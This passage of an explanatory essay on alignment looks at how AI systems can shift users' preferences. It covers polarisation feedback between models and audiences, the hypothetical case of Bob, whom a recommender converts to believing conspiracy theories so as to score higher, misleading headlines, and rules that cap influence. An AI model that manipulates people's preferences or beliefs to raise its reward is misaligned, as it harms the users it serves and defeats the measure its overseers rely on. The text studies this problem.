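With *k* = 0.6, a distance of 0.05 grows to 0.06, then 0.07, and eventually settles at about 0.4. With *k* = 0.4, it shrinks to 0.04, then 0.03, and eventually disappears. At the threshold, *k* = 0.5, the audience's influence is just strong enough to preserve a small difference. If both models learn from all users, the average is zero and they return to the centre in one round.

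In the full simulation, Törnberg and colleagues again found growth under some plausible settings and none under others. The feedback loop requires users to notice the differences between the two trained copies and choose between them accordingly, but they did not test whether real users would do this.

Pooling feedback would also be difficult if competing companies serve the audiences. A single model could instead adapt its answers to each user. In an exploratory test with one run per model, Mistral-7B learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers on roughly a fifth of the questions. Adapting answers this way might reduce the differences between companies' models, but people would still receive different answers depending on their politics.

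### Judging a policy when preferences change

Glickman and Sharot could call the change in their participants a bias because they knew that half the arrays were more sad. Most requests to an AI have no known correct answer, and developers use people's preferences as the standard. If the policy changes those preferences, someone has to decide whether to use the earlier or the later ones.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts with ordinary tastes and rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and a believer rates it at +100. If the system does nothing, he goes back to his ordinary tastes. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and the system shows him conspiracy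 theories three times in a row:

| Preferences used to judge | Total score | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Do nothing |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Show conspiracy theories |
| Bob's at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Show conspiracy theories |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems make this choice implicitly. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time uses the preferences people have at each moment. RLHF resembles the last row, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising against it for a long time resembles the first row.

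How far ahead the system plans also matters. Judged moment by moment, showing Bob one conspiracy theory scores −100 and showing him two scores 0, so doing this is worthwhile only if the system shows him at least three. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change people's preferences if the new ones allow a higher average score. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore create a new reason to influence users. Planning only for the short term has its own problem. A system that looks one step ahead would use misleading headlines, because they win clicks today and lose readers' trust only later.

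Whether it is safe to judge by Bob's original preferences depends on when the developers measure them. If he already believes conspiracy theories when they fit the reward model, the policy that scores best will keep showing them to him and win him back if he loses interest. Refitting the reward model later does not help, because by then he is asking for more of them.

Retraining therefore has two fixed points. In one, Bob has ordinary tastes and the system does nothing. In the other, he is a believer and the system keeps him one. Each outcome is best according to the preferences Bob has in it. Outcomes in earlier sections could be ranked because the measure of success stayed the same, whereas here it depends on the outcome.

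Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine another problem with relying on past preferences. In their mathematical model, each person has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of the person's values and pulls those values towards the estimate. Suppose circumstances shift by 0.01 per step, and people close a tenth of the gap between their values and their circumstances in each step. Without an assistant, their values end up trailing their circumstances by 0.1. Suppose the assistant also pulls their values a fifth of the way back towards its estimate in each step, while the estimate closes 5% of the gap to their current values. Their values then end up trailing by 0.5, or by 0.14 if the estimate closes half the gap per step. But the calculation assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values, a standard that was missing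 in Bob's case.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the standard and find a fault in each. The most cautious accepts a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. This standard could also forbid a tutor or therapist from changing anyone who was unwilling at first.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to permit influence but limit it. Their rule compares people's expected preferences under the AI's policy with their expected preferences under some baseline policy:

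sum over all steps of the distance between the two ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies to the distance at each step. Kanwal and Tran intend this to prevent rapid change, but as written it would allow the largest permitted shift to happen in a single step.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that, under a site's policy, the share of his viewing time that Bob wants to spend on conspiracy videos is 20%, 30% and 40% in three successive months, and that *B* is 30 percentage points:

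| Baseline | Share Bob would want in each month | Total distance | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 | No |
| The most popular videos | 15%, 25%, 35% | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | Yes |

The site's policy and Bob's preferences under it are the same in both rows.

Averages can also hide influence. If a company computed expected preferences over all its users, a policy that pushed half of them to the left and half to the right could appear to have no influence. The policies Williams and colleagues found would also barely change the average, because they affected so few people.

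Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, but suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They recognise that no intervention is a poor baseline when people's existing course is harmful, as in addiction, because a system that helped someone quit would use up its allowed influence. Another of their constraints requires that people would endorse the outcome afterwards. Bob would endorse the outcome once converted, so this test cannot replace a limit on influence.

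A company that has chosen a baseline still has to estimate how people would have developed under it. It could withhold a new system from a random group of users and compare them with the rest. This comparison becomes harder once an assistant is in wide use, because people without it still work and talk with its users and read what they write.
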